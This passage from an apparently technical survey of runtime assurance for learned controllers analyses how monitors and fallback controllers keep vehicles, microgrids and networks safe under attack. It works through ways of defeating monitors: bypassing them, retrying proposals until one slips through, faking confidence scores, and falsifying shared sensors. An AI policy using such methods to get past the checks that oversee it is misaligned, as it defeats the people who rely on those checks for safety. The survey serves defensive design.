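Any of the premises can fail while the others hold. A command overwritten between the monitor and the motors violates premise 1. A false satellite position can violate premise 2, and *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) finds that existing guarantees assume the monitor's estimation error is zero or random, never chosen by an adversary. Premise 3 is false on an icy road where the vehicle can brake at only 3 m/s². Premise 4 is false if a robot's safe set rules out collisions but its operator also needs it to reach the charger. *Towards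 Safe World Models* (2026) also treats trustworthy observations, the authority to intervene and a fast enough response as separate conditions for a designer to establish.

### Certifying a whole set of commands

Premise 1 is more complicated than it sounds if the monitor can make mistakes. In an unreviewed draft, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out what such a monitor must guarantee to keep safety independent of the policy. They conclude that it must certify a whole set of commands at once instead of judging each proposal separately.

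A command is recoverable if the switching condition, applied to the plant's true state, would accept it. The monitor has only an estimate of the state, so it cannot determine with certainty which commands are recoverable. It computes a set C of commands to accept. If the policy's proposed command is in C, the actuators execute it; otherwise, the fallback controller takes over.

Their theorem states that, for the worst possible policy,

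probability of executing an unrecoverable proposal = probability that C contains an unrecoverable command.

The proof is short. If every command in C is recoverable, no proposal can do damage, because the actuators execute only proposals that are in C. If C contains an unrecoverable command, some policy will propose it. Wan and colleagues give this policy access to the true state, all the sensor noise so far and C itself. A guarantee that holds against such a policy also covers a faulty network, a backdoored one, or a planner that has learned where the monitor is weak.

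When the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 27.5 metres, the recoverable commands run from full braking up to an acceleration of 1.95 m/s². If the monitor calculates that limit correctly, an attacker can choose any value in the range without causing a collision. If the monitor wrongly sets the limit at 2.5 m/s², years of test drives could still go well, because a well-behaved policy might never propose anything between 1.95 and 2.5 at that distance. An attacker would propose 2.5 at the first opportunity, and the vehicle would then need about 14 centimetres more space than it has to avoid a collision.

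For a run of T periods, the theorem gives the bound

probability of leaving the safe set ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

where αₜ is an upper limit on the probability that C contains an unrecoverable command in period t, and η is the remaining risk in the safety case for the fallback controller. The bound stays the same if somebody replaces the policy, even maliciously and in the middle of a run. A bad policy makes the fallback controller take over more often, which costs performance but not safety.

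The sum can grow large. At ten decisions a second, the vehicle's monitor makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of error, the bound on the chance of at least one error in an hour is 3.6%. To meet aviation's standard of one failure in a billion hours, the chance of error per decision would have to be about 3 in 100 trillion.

Wan and colleagues therefore recommend making the check itself deterministic. The monitor maintains a region that, with high probability, contains the true state throughout the run, and it accepts only commands that are recoverable from every state in that region. The probability that the true state lies outside the region at some point during the run then replaces the α terms. If the range sensor reads 28 metres and can be wrong by up to half a metre, the monitor uses 27.5 metres and limits acceleration to 1.95 m/s².

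The region must stay valid whichever policy controls the plant. If engineers derive it from recordings of a normal policy, an attacker could steer the plant into unusual states where the estimator performs worse. A limit on the sensor's error that holds in every state avoids this problem.

The equation for a single period is exact, but the bound for a whole run is sufficient for safety, not necessary, because an unrecoverable command doesn't always end in a crash. The policy may then brake harder than the fallback controller would and stop in time.

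The theorem includes Simplex, barrier filters and shields as special cases, so it agrees with the older results. The draft adds an account of uncertain state estimates and of policies that can try more than once.

### Why retries defeat a test of single proposals

Many newer planners generate several candidate commands, or propose another when the monitor rejects the last one. Suppose the monitor tests each candidate separately and has a 5% chance of accepting an unrecoverable one. If the tests are independent and all k candidates are unrecoverable, the probability that at least one gets through is

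1 − 0.95ᵏ.

This probability is 40% for ten tries and 92% for 50. It applies even to a planner that isn't malicious, if the planner keeps trying until the monitor accepts something.

In Wan and colleagues' example, the safety of each candidate depends on a different component of the state, and the monitor measures each component with independent noise. Every candidate is dangerous, but each has a separate 5% chance of looking safe because of the noise. A monitor that ran a new batch of random simulations for every proposal would have much the same problem. The vehicle's policy could propose accelerations of 3.00, 2.99, 2.98 m/s² and so on until one batch happened to make the proposal look safe.

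These figures assume that the tests are independent. If every test uses the same range reading and nothing else is random, the same error affects them all, and trying again gains little. At the other extreme, if the errors never coincide, their probabilities add up to 50% after ten tries and 100% after 20. Engineers who don't know how the errors are related have to plan for the second case. They could require an error rate of 0.5% per test, which keeps the total to 5% for ten tries, but they would then have to enforce the limit of ten. A monitor that calculates C once per period needs no such limit, because the fiftieth proposal is checked against the same set as the first.

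A monitor that checks only one proposal per period can still be vulnerable to repeated attempts, since at ten periods a second the policy can make up to ten attempts a second. A strict rule for returning control helps because it makes the policy wait after each rejection.

The monitor may use information from the policy as long as this information can't make it accept an unrecoverable command. Letting the policy's suggestions narrow C is harmless, but skipping the check whenever the policy reports high confidence would let an attacker avoid the check by faking high confidence. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* proposes a filter that becomes more cautious when the policy's confidence score is low. Its argument that this helps assumes that the policy is more likely to act unsafely when confidence is low, and an attacker can make that assumption false. If the ordinary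 filter always stays on, though, a faked score removes only the extra caution.

### No way round the monitor

The theorem also assumes what Wan and colleagues call the no-bypass rule, that the policy can reach the actuators only through the monitor. If an attacker can bypass the monitor in a fraction p of control periods, the probability of executing an unrecoverable command is at least p times the rate at which the attacker chooses such commands, and the attacker may choose them every time. For the vehicle, a bypass that works in 1% of control periods gives the attacker one unchecked command every ten seconds on average, however good the monitor is.

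In computer security, a reference monitor is a component that checks every request before it takes effect. Nobody should be able to bypass it or tamper with it, and it should be simple enough to verify. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) compares this idea with Simplex and points out that specifying what a monitor should decide does not establish that an implementation has these properties, which the hardware and software have to provide.

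In early Simplex designs, all the components ran as ordinary application programs, so safety also depended on the operating system beneath them. A later version moved the monitor and fallback controller to an FPGA, a separate programmable chip. *S3A* (2012) used this separation to defend against malware in the main controller. It cites Stuxnet, malware that reprogrammed an industrial controller, as evidence that attackers can compromise even a controller that its operators trust. It also assumes that trusted engineers install updates in person, which rules out attacks through the update process.

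The separation can also be within one processor. *Protecting Actuators in Safety-Critical IoT Systems from Control Spoofing Attacks* (2019) removes the control software's direct access to the actuators and makes it submit each command to a checker in a protected part of the chip. The quadcopter in *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* has a checker of this kind, which tests whether the signal to each motor is within an expected range. This test catches an attack that stops the propellers in flight.

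But even a checker that nobody can bypass has to test each command against the vehicle's current state, as the switching condition does. Full acceleration is always within the vehicle's normal range of commands, and it is harmless 100 metres from the obstacle but causes a crash at 26 metres. A check against a fixed range would allow it at both distances.

In the rover built by Nesti and colleagues, isolation extends to individual ports and devices. The computer has two Ethernet ports and two USB ports, and the hypervisor gives each virtual machine one of each. The protected virtual machine connects to the lidar and the motors and has no Internet access. The neural network's virtual machine has the camera and the wireless connection. The two communicate through a pair of one-way memory buffers. The protected side writes distances into one buffer and reads the network's commands from the other,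 and the network has no other route to the motors.

Isolation has to cover timing as well as access. Software on the network's side could delay the monitor by overloading memory that both sides use, so the hypervisor divides up the cache and reserves memory bandwidth. Communication between the two sides adds little delay, with more than 99% of round trips taking 10 microseconds or less. But the pendulum's slowest cycle, including the network's computation, took 3.98 of the available 4 milliseconds. If the network had been slightly slower, it would sometimes have missed its deadline and the fallback would have taken over.

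To simulate an attack, Nesti and colleagues let an outside user double the network's output, which raised the rover's top speed from 1 to 2 m/s. Near walls, the protected side limited the speed to 1.5 or 1 m/s, depending on the distance. The rover weaved more than usual but reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop. They report a single run of this kind. It tested the speed limits but not the isolation, because the simulated attacker did not try to break out of the virtual machine.

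Running the policy and the monitor on the same chip also leaves a physical risk. Unless the hardware prevents it, an attacker who could use Rowhammer against the policy's weights might in principle flip bits in the monitor's memory too, because neighbouring memory cells may belong to different virtual machines. Putting the monitor on a separate chip with its own memory removes this risk but requires extra hardware.

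The theorem covers a single monitor on a single path to the actuators, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that monitors on separate channels would require a new analysis. A car might have one monitor for the brakes and another for the steering, for example, but whether a steering angle is safe depends on how hard the car is braking.

### The attack on the microgrid controller

Damare and colleagues attacked the learned policy in their simulated microgrid and compared the results with and without the monitor. The solar inverter's voltage had to stay within 3% of 0.48 kV. Each run lasted ten seconds, with a control period of 3.2 milliseconds. In the first of three configurations, the solar inverter was the microgrid's only source and was connected to the main grid. The second was disconnected from the main grid and added a diesel generator, and the third also added a discharging battery.

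On the main grid, the learned policy brought the voltage close to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the fallback controller. It was also faster in the other two configurations, and it never triggered the switching condition in the 100 ordinary test runs for each configuration. These tests did not reveal the weakness that the attack later exposed.

The attack used the value estimate from the policy's training to find the direction in which a small change to the state would do the most harm. It shifted the state by a random amount in that direction and checked whether the policy's command there would trigger the switching condition. From 100,000 starting states, the attack found 8, 6 and 5 adversarial states in the three configurations, a success rate of at most 0.008%.

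All 19 led to voltage violations without the monitor, and none did with it. In every case the monitor switched to the fallback controller and later returned control to the policy.

The monitor received only the plant's current state, the proposed command and the name of the controller in charge, so it needed no information about the network's weights or the attack. The policy ran on a computer outside the simulator, and its commands could reach the inverter only through the monitor, which satisfied the no-bypass rule. The round trip took 4.34 milliseconds, longer than a control period, so each command arrived one period late, but the monitor still checked it against the current state.

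Each run began with the simulated plant actually in the adversarial state, so the attack left the monitor with a true reading. The search also counted a state as adversarial only if the policy's command would trigger the switching condition, so the monitor was bound to catch every case it selected. The experiment is good evidence that the fallback controller can recover the plant after a switch. By the theorem, however, the only dangerous commands that matter are those the monitor would accept, and the experiment does not test whether an attacker could find one.

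The attacker also did not keep control of the policy after a run started. In the same study, the dummy controller that kept raising the voltage comes closer to a policy under hostile control, although it did nothing to evade the monitor.

Damare and colleagues also retrained the policy on the adversarial states while the fallback controller was in charge. When the rule for returning control looked two periods ahead, the retrained policies, run without the monitor, still caused violations from some of these states. With three or four periods, they caused none. In the first configuration, the fallback controller was in charge for 56 periods under the two-period rule, 88 under the three-period rule and 128 under the four-period rule, so the longer rules provided more data for retraining. However, the tests used the same states as the retraining, so they are weak evidence of resistance to new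 attacks.

In these experiments, the designers had a model that closely matched the simulated microgrid. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, a later version of the work, reports that the method also maintained safety under attack when the designers had only an approximate model with a known limit on its error.

### Which attacks the monitor contains

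If premises 2 to 4 hold, the monitor contains every attack that can affect the plant only through the commands it checks. In the table of attacks, these are false readings sent only to the policy, commands overwritten before the check, poisoned demonstrations, malicious simulators, trojans inside the controller, flipped bits in the policy's weights and false gains from an AI agent.

The guarantee also holds against printed patches if the monitor doesn't rely on the camera, as on Nesti and colleagues' rover, where the monitor uses only the lidar. It holds against poisoned recordings of the plant if the engineers designed the monitor and fallback controller from other data. In all these cases the plant stays in the safe set, but the policy may still fail at its task every time.

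Pushes and provocations by other road users act on the plant or its surroundings, so a check on commands cannot stop them directly. The monitor contains them only if they stay within the disturbances its model allows for, which is part of premise 3.

An attacker who overwrites commands after the check or compromises the actuators breaks premise 1. A monitor placed before the point of attack can't contain such an attack, however accurate its model and sensors are. An attacker who feeds false signals to a shared sensor breaks premise 2 but not premise 1, because every command still passes through the monitor, which checks it against the wrong state.

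## When the attacker also deceives the monitor

Suppose the vehicle's monitor uses the same range sensor as the learned policy, and the sensor reports the gap as 5 metres longer than it is. At 20 m/s, with the policy proposing full acceleration, the monitor has to switch to the fallback at a gap of 27.77 metres. It does switch when the reading falls to 27.77, but the true gap is then only 22.77 metres. The vehicle brakes fully and hits the obstacle at

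√(20² − 2 × 8 × 22.77) ≈ 6 m/s.

With the same false reading and no monitor, the vehicle hit the obstacle at 7 m/s, so runtime assurance achieved very little. The monitor and the fallback controller both worked as designed. But premise 2 was false, and the monitor applied the switching condition as if the vehicle were 5 metres further back than it was.

Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single fault defeats two components that should back each other up. If the policy and the monitor each made a dangerous mistake in one decision out of 1,000, independently, both would be wrong at once in one decision out of a million. If a shared sensor caused all the mistakes, both would be wrong in one decision out of 1,000, and the monitor would add no protection. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on the state estimates that safety filters rely on, and Rober and colleagues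 point out that such attacks can change the behaviour of the whole system.

Two components can also share a weakness without sharing a sensor. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that when the same learned model both chooses actions and evaluates them, the two functions can fail together because they share data and internal representations. Developing components separately does not guarantee that they will fail independently. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, cites a classic experiment in which separately written versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

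### A checker with the same evidence

Xia measured how much protection a checker loses when it shares its evidence with the component it checks. The test used a simulated local electricity network with 26 solar installations. An AI agent, or any other proposer, asks to let some of the installations export more power. A software gate predicts the resulting voltages and approves the request if they all stay within 5% of the nominal value. The proposer and the gate use the same estimate of the network's state, which relies partly on data reported by the installations.

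The test was demanding because all 1,654 requests would bring the highest voltage close to the limit. With true data, the gate rejected 99% of the unsafe requests in the attack test. When an attacker falsified the solar data, the gate approved 95% of these unsafe requests, even though it included standard checks for bad data. Asking the same installations for a second reading only reduced the approval rate to 94%. Tightening the voltage limit by 1% reduced it to 22%, but the gate then also rejected every safe request.

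The gate worked much better with independent evidence. Xia gave it readings from four smart meters that the attacker could not reach, and had it test part of each change before approving the rest. It then approved only 3.1% of the unsafe requests. It also rejected 22% of the safe ones, up from 3%, but all of the rejected safe requests were within 1% of the limit, where small meter errors matter most.

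The benefit depended on how the gate used the meters. A gate that only checked for large discrepancies between the meters and the state estimate approved 58% of the unsafe requests. The successful gate started its prediction from the meter readings instead of the estimated voltages at those points. Adding the same readings to the state estimate was less effective because the false data outweighed them. When both methods were set to reject about the same share of safe requests, the gate approved 8% of unsafe requests if it used the readings directly and 32% if they were added to the estimate.

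Even the successful gate still relied on the falsified solar data to predict the voltage rise, and an attacker who targeted it specifically got 87% of unsafe requests through in a new set of tests. Xia changed the prediction to use the operator's own settings, which reduced the figure to 20%. Errors in the network's records were also hard to catch. When the records listed a solar installation on the wrong phase of the three-phase network, the gate approved 12% of unsafe requests, partly because it used the same records to interpret the meters.

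This single-author study simulated one network and considered steady voltages instead of a fast-moving plant. Reading a smart meter on demand takes minutes, so a vehicle could not use the same remedy. But the original gate failed because it had no information that could have contradicted the proposer, and that problem is not specific to electricity.

### How many false sensors a monitor can tolerate

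With a second sensor, the monitor can tell that something is wrong but not which sensor to trust. Suppose the vehicle has two range sensors, one reading 30 metres and the other 25, and the attacker can control at most one of them. Either the gap is 30 metres and the second reading is false, or it is 25 metres and the first is false, and both explanations fit the data equally well. At 20 m/s, holding speed for another control period is safe if the gap is 30 metres but not if it is 25.

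With a third range sensor, the monitor can identify the false reading, because the two uncompromised sensors agree. If the attacker can control two sensors, the monitor needs five, because with four, two might read 30 and two might read 25. In general, the monitor needs at least 2q + 1 identical sensors to outvote q false ones. With only 2q, the attacker can create a tie by falsifying q of them, and the monitor cannot tell which half is false.

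Sensors that measure different quantities can also check one another if the monitor has a model of the plant. For example, the monitor can calculate a vehicle's speed from successive position readings, although it can't determine position from speed readings alone. Control theorists call a system observable if its readings over several steps, together with the model and the commands, determine its state. Secure state estimation extends this idea to cases where an attacker may have falsified some of the readings.

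Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) proved the basic result for linear systems without measurement noise in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*. The state can be recovered despite q false sensors if and only if any two different starting states, under the same commands, would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. The reasoning is the same as for the range sensors. Under each explanation of the data, at most q sensors are false, so at most 2q are false under one explanation or the other. If the two states produce different readings on more than 2q sensors, at least one of those sensors is correct under both explanations, but its readings can match only one of them.

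Equivalently, the system must remain observable after losing any 2q sensors. *On Redundant Observability* (2018) shows that this is the same problem as correcting errors in a transmitted message. A code can correct q wrong symbols only if any two valid messages differ in more than 2q places.

Redundancy can therefore correct only a limited number of false measurements. *Secure Estimation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles against Adversarial Cyber Attacks* (2016) puts the limit at just under half the total, or three out of eight. Its decoder can reach this limit even if the attacker moves from sensor to sensor. Many systems can correct far fewer because some of their motions affect only a few sensors.

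When the condition fails, a monitor can still compute which states are possible. In *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) take each sufficiently large group of sensors in turn, assume that none of them is under attack, and find the states that fit their readings. They simulated a vehicle on a plane with eight sensors, two for each component of its position and velocity. With three sensors under attack, four states fitted the data, and the readings could not identify the true one. The calculation had to consider 56 groups of five sensors, and the number of groups grows so quickly with the number of sensors that Tan and colleagues doubt the method would scale to large systems.

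### The condition for runtime assurance

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* applies this theory to a monitor and a fallback controller. The attacker controls the learned policy and can send any values on q of the measurement channels, the separate streams of readings that reach the monitor. The monitor must not interrupt the policy while the plant is inside a trigger set, a region within the recoverable set where switching is unnecessary. The paper's theorem is that such a monitor can guarantee safety if and only if the plant's state remains observable no matter which 2q channels are removed.

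The condition is sufficient because it lets the monitor calculate the true state despite the attack, and the usual Simplex proof then applies.

For the other half, suppose the condition fails. The plant can then move in some direction that affects at most 2q channels. The attacked policy drives the plant in that direction and out of the safe set, while the attacker makes half of the affected channels look as though the plant had stayed where it was. The other half honestly report the movement. Two explanations now fit the data:

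- The plant is leaving the safe set, and the channels that show no movement are false.
- The plant is still inside the trigger set, and the channels that show movement are false.

Under its rule, the monitor must not interrupt the plant in the second case. The readings are identical in both cases, so it can't interrupt in the first case either, even with a more accurate model, a faster computer or a better-trained attack detector.

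The rule about the trigger set is essential to the theorem because a monitor that kept the fallback controller in charge permanently would be safe whatever the sensors reported. The condition determines whether the monitor can keep the plant safe without interrupting a policy that is doing no harm.

The theorem also assumes that the switch takes effect without delay and that the attacker cannot change which channels are false. An unpublished companion manuscript reportedly finds that attackers who can change them defeat some systems that withstand attacks on a fixed set of channels. The guarantee requires noiseless readings, because unbounded random noise always leaves some chance of error. But the impossibility result holds at every noise level, since adding the same noise to two identical sets of readings does not make them easier to tell apart.

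An attack also works only if the policy can push the plant in the hidden direction. In a model with six state variables, a policy needed at least three actuators to do this. The attacker needs an accurate model of the plant too. When the attacker's model was off by 1%, the mismatch in the false readings was large enough to detect in 92% of random trials, compared with 76% when it was off by 0.5%. Keeping the plant's details secret therefore offers some protection, but not reliably.

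### Observing only what matters for safety

A monitor only has to determine whether the plant is approaching the edge of the safe set, so ambiguity about the rest of the state is harmless. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* therefore proves a weaker condition: after any 2q channels are removed, the remaining ones must still determine the quantities in the safety requirement.

The vehicle with eight sensors shows the difference. If the attacker controls one of them and the two sensors for the same position coordinate disagree, the monitor cannot tell which is right, because speed readings do not reveal position. But the speed in each direction can be determined from four sensors, two that measure it directly and two whose successive position readings imply it, so one false sensor can't hide it. The monitor can therefore enforce a speed limit, but it cannot always tell whether the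 vehicle has crossed a boundary on the ground. Tan and colleagues proved in 2024 that a condition of this kind is sufficient for safe control. The later paper adds that it is necessary for a monitor that must leave the policy alone inside the trigger set.

The main example in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* is a mobile phone network with six cells arranged in a ring. A learned policy balances the load between cells, and the network is safe as long as no cell's load strays too far from its target. The monitor has eight channels. Six carry figures derived from reports sent by users' phones, which an attacker can manipulate. The other two carry counts made inside the base stations, which the attacker cannot falsify.

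The monitor can tolerate only one false channel if the safety requirement covers all six cells or three of them, two if it covers a single cell, and three if it covers only the total load. Across 32 simulated networks of various shapes, stating the requirement in terms of total load raised the number of false channels the monitor could tolerate in 78% of cases, but never when the cells formed a one-way chain.

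An operator can't choose a requirement just because it is easy to monitor, though. A network whose total load is normal may still have one badly overloaded cell. Changing the requirement from the load on every cell to the total load makes the monitor harder to deceive because it has less to protect, but the argument then depends on premise 4 to cover what the monitor no longer protects.

### Channels the attacker cannot reach

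The original condition allows for false readings on any channel. If engineers know that the attacker cannot tamper with some channels, they need to consider only attacks on the others.

In the six-cell network, this knowledge makes no difference with two trusted counters. Two counters do not determine the network's state by themselves, so the monitor still depends on the handsets and can tolerate only one false channel. With three trusted counters, the monitor can tolerate two false channels if any channel might be false, but it can tolerate all six handset channels being false if only those can be, because the three counters determine the state without them.

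Each extra trusted channel helps a little or not at all until the trusted channels together determine the state. The improvement is then sudden, because the number of false channels elsewhere no longer matters. In the vehicle's case, if the monitor has one trusted range sensor and one trusted speed sensor, it does not matter how many cameras or satellite signals an attacker falsifies.

Choosing where to put the trusted sensors is a mathematical problem, and intuition is a poor guide. The monitor could tolerate two false channels when two trusted counters were in neighbouring cells, but only one when they were on opposite sides of the ring. The best arrangement depends on the network, so this result doesn't justify clustering sensors in other networks.

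Authentication alone doesn't make a channel trustworthy. A cryptographic signature proves which device sent a reading and that nobody altered it on the way. But a lidar that receives false laser pulses will sign and send a false distance. Engineers have to consider attacks on what the sensor measures as well as attacks on its messages.

Some systems have no trusted channel. One proposal for networks run by several AI agents gives each agent a trust score based on how well its reports match what the others expect. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* tested a score of this type with five agents that honestly reported what their falsified data implied. During a run in which the network left its safe set, no agent's score fell below 0.48 out of 1, because the method detects disagreement and the attack had made the agents agree. When one agent gave a wrong report on its own, the same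 method cut its score from 1.00 to 0.02.

### How much weight the theorem can bear

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* is a single-author preprint whose code is not yet public. Its experiments use a linear model of a radio network's load, with no moving machine or camera. The central condition is better supported than these limitations suggest, because it follows closely from the published theory of secure state estimation and its proof is short enough to check by hand. The numbers of tolerable channels are for one small, symmetrical network, and the preprint claims only the mechanisms, not those numbers.

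For a real plant, the standard test can overestimate how many false channels the monitor can tolerate. Some directions in the six-cell model are completely hidden only because the ring is perfectly symmetrical, and the slightest error in a model breaks that symmetry. When the author fitted a model to 400 samples of the network's behaviour, with an error of only 0.14%, the test gave a tolerance of three false channels, although the correct number was one. The fitted model made the hidden directions visible in principle, but so faintly that ordinary noise would conceal them. Engineers should therefore count a direction as observable only if it is visible by a stated margin.

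Many plants do not fit the theorem's linear equations. Wan and colleagues prove a more general bound without assuming anything about the plant's equations or the type of sensor, so it also applies to a camera whose images a neural network interprets.

Take two possible states and a command that is recoverable in one of them but not in the other. For the vehicle at 20 m/s, the states could be gaps of 30 and 25 metres, and the command could be to hold speed. Three quantities describe the monitor's position:

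- α is the highest acceptable probability that the monitor will permit an unrecoverable command when the gap is 25 metres.
- β is the highest acceptable probability that it will refuse to hold speed when the gap is 30 metres.
- δ measures how well the monitor's data distinguish the two states. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that any pattern in the data has under the two states, so it is 0 if the data always look alike and 1 if they never do.

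The bound is

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The proof compares the probability that the monitor permits the command in each state. This probability must be at least 1 − β at 30 metres and at most α at 25 metres. The monitor's decision depends only on its data, so the two probabilities can differ by at most δ. Therefore 1 − β − α is at most δ, which rearranges to the bound.

If an attacker makes the two gaps look identical, δ is 0, and a monitor that permits the command 90% of the time at 30 metres must also permit it 90% of the time at 25 metres. If δ is 0.3 and the operator will accept a 1% risk of permitting the command at 25 metres, where it is dangerous, the monitor must refuse it at least 69% of the time at 30 metres, where it is harmless.

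Collecting more data helps only if the data differ between the two states. If the noise is ordinary and random, more readings can gradually reveal a small difference, but not one that no sensor registers. The monitor could also issue test commands and observe the response, but this doesn't help if the response looks the same in both states.

Safe operation is still possible under the bound. Designers may be able to rule out one of the states in advance, for example by limiting where the machine can go. The monitor can also restrict the controller to commands that are recoverable in both states, such as full braking in the vehicle. To be reliable in both states, it must reject any command that is safe in only one.

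### Acting on every possible state

A monitor that takes this cautious approach calculates all the states consistent with its readings and switches to the fallback if any of them is too close to the edge. If the attacker controls no more channels than the designer assumed, the true state is always among them, so the monitor never switches too late because of a false reading. The safety filters in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) and *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) also compute sets of possible states and apply the same principle to individual commands.

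For the vehicle with two range sensors, one of which may be giving a false reading, this means the monitor acts on the shorter reading. If the true gap is 25 metres and the false sensor reads 30, the monitor uses 25. If the attacker instead lowers the false reading below the true gap, the monitor brakes earlier than necessary but still safely.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* compared five monitors on the six-cell network, testing each against the same attack on two channels. A load deviation above 1 is unsafe.

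| How the monitor uses its readings | Largest load deviation | When the fallback takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one consistent state, and the attacker influences which | 52.9 (unsafe from step 16) | Never |
| Finds the best overall fit to all the readings | 0.770 | Step 14 |
| Switches as soon as the consistent states disagree | 0.228 | Step 5 |
| Switches when any consistent state is near the edge | 0.580 | Step 13 |
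| Does the same, but with states that are a few steps old | 18.5 (unsafe from step 16) | Step 18 |

The monitor that acted on every consistent state kept the network safe and left the policy in control for eight steps longer than the one that switched at the first disagreement. It had to project the possible states forward to the present because calculating a state takes readings from several steps. Without the projection, the monitor responded to an earlier state of the network and switched two steps too late.

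The monitor that used the best overall fit also survived, and it allowed the policy one more step. This is weak evidence in its favour, because the attack was not designed against that monitor, which has no guarantee. The two enormous deviations should not be taken literally, because a linear model lets the load grow without limit.

With noisy readings, the set of possible states becomes larger, and the monitor has to switch earlier. Let v be the largest total noise over the monitor's observation period and γ a measure of how strongly the safety-relevant quantities show up after the removal of any 2q channels. Any two consistent states can then differ in those quantities by at most

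D = 2v/γ.

In the six-cell example, γ is 0.913. The monitor switches at a deviation of 0.30, and the operator wants the policy to keep control up to 0.20, so D must not exceed 0.10. If v is 0.03, D is about 0.07 and the policy keeps control. If v is 0.1, D is about 0.22, and the monitor may interrupt the policy when nothing is wrong. Safety holds in both cases as long as the noise stays within the assumed limit, but unnecessary interruptions reduce availability, the share of time the learned policy is allowed to do its task.

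An attacker can exploit the same caution. On an empty road, an attacker who controls one of the vehicle's two range sensors can make it read 10 metres, and the monitor must brake because the obstacle might be real. The attacker can do this at any time, for as long as they like. In the six-cell network, an attacked policy can force a switch by moving the load along the hidden direction until one of the possible states reaches the edge of the trigger set.

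Full braking is an unusually convenient fallback because the vehicle can do it without knowing the gap. A drone that has to steer away from an obstacle needs to know which side the obstacle is on. If it could be on either side, switching to the fallback helps only if the fallback has a manoeuvre that is safe in both cases, such as stopping in the air. A fallback that calculates its commands from the same false readings as the policy could steer the drone into the obstacle.

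The trade-off between safety and availability matters most when the attacker controls a sensor but not the policy. An attacker who controls the policy can already trigger the fallback by proposing an unsafe command, but false sensor readings let an attacker interrupt a policy that is working perfectly, and repeated interruptions have drawbacks of their own. The designer can prevent this by adding enough trusted channels to determine the safety-relevant quantities. False readings then no longer enlarge the set of states the monitor treats as possible, so they do not trigger the fallback.

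## Safety filters designed for attacked sensors

A monitor can work with false readings if the error has a known limit. Suppose the vehicle's designer assumes an attacker can shift the range reading by up to 5 metres in either direction. A reading of 40 metres then means the gap is between 35 and 45 metres, and the monitor applies the switching condition to the shortest possible gap. At 20 m/s, with the policy proposing full acceleration, the monitor now switches to the fallback at a reading of 32.77 metres instead of 27.77. If the attacker has made the readings 5 metres too long, the true gap at that moment is 27.77 metres, and the vehicle stops in time.

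Without an attack, this allowance makes the vehicle brake 5 metres earlier than necessary. An attacker can double that to 10 metres by shortening the readings, because the reading then falls to 32.77 metres when the true gap is still 37.77. The attack also keeps the vehicle at least 10 metres from the obstacle, because the reading there is 5 metres and the monitor has to allow for a true gap of zero.

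The allowance fails if the attacker introduces a larger error than it covers. If the readings are 10 metres too long, the vehicle brakes at a true gap of 22.77 metres and hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s, as it did with a 5-metre error and no allowance.

Filters for more complicated machines also look for a command that is safe for every possible state. The vehicle is an easy case because full braking is safe at every gap and the designer already knows how large the error can be, in metres.

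### A margin for estimation error

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, kept a single state estimate and added a margin to the barrier filter. The ordinary filter requires dh/dt ≥ −αh. Theirs evaluates both sides at the estimated state and requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh + e(A + B‖u‖)

where e is the largest possible estimation error, and A and B measure how steeply the terms of the condition change with the state. The margin grows with the size of the command u because the effect of a strong command is uncertain when the state is uncertain. If the error never exceeds e and the filter always finds a command that satisfies this condition, the plant stays safe.

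If the vehicle's speed is known exactly and α is 1 per second, A is 1 and B is 0. The filter then behaves as if the obstacle were 5 metres nearer than the reading. At 20 m/s, it allows full acceleration until the reading falls to 57.5 metres, instead of 52.5.

A barrier function that can always satisfy the stricter condition is called measurement-robust. At every state, either the command must influence h strongly enough to outweigh the uncertainty, or the plant must be safe by a wide enough margin without any command. Such a function may not exist if e is large.

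Dean and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle. Its estimator had learned from 800 camera images to recognise position and tilt. With the ordinary barrier filter, the Segway left its safe set although the estimation error never exceeded 0.183. The new filter, designed for errors of up to 0.2, kept it safe even though the largest error in that run was 0.201. Dean and colleagues also note that when no command satisfies such a filter's condition, engineers often let the filter violate it at a high penalty, which keeps the software running but gives up the guarantee.

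Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, designed a margin that doesn't require knowing e in advance. It depends only on how strongly the command influences h, and it works with any ordinary barrier function if the actuators have no limits. The plant stays in its original safe set when errors are small, but larger errors can push h below zero by a limited amount that grows with the error.

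For the vehicle, an h of −2 metres means a collision. The designer could prevent this by adding a buffer, but choosing the buffer's width again requires a bound on the error. Real brakes also have limits, so the vehicle doesn't meet the condition that makes the method always available.

### From altered pixels to possible positions

Neither method calculates how large the estimation error can become under attack. For a camera, the attack budget limits the change in each pixel's brightness, while the filter needs a limit in metres and degrees. GUARDIAN, the safety filter that Rober and colleagues developed, makes this conversion in every control period:

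1. The attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, so the true image lies within ε of the received one. A verification tool called CROWN calculates a lower and an upper limit on the network's estimate for all images in that range.
2. GUARDIAN widens these limits by the network's ordinary estimation error, for which engineers establish a bound after training. The result is a box of possible states that contains the true one.
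3. For every state in the box and every allowed disturbance, it predicts the next state under the proposed command and looks up the value function V, which the designer computed beforehand by standard reachability analysis. It keeps the lowest value.
4. If the lowest value is zero or more, the command goes through. Otherwise, GUARDIAN issues the command that makes the lowest value as high as possible.

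CROWN bounds the network's output from below and above with two linear functions. For a single linear neuron, an attacker can reach these bounds exactly. For a full network, the bounds are usually looser, which makes the filter more cautious but not unsafe.

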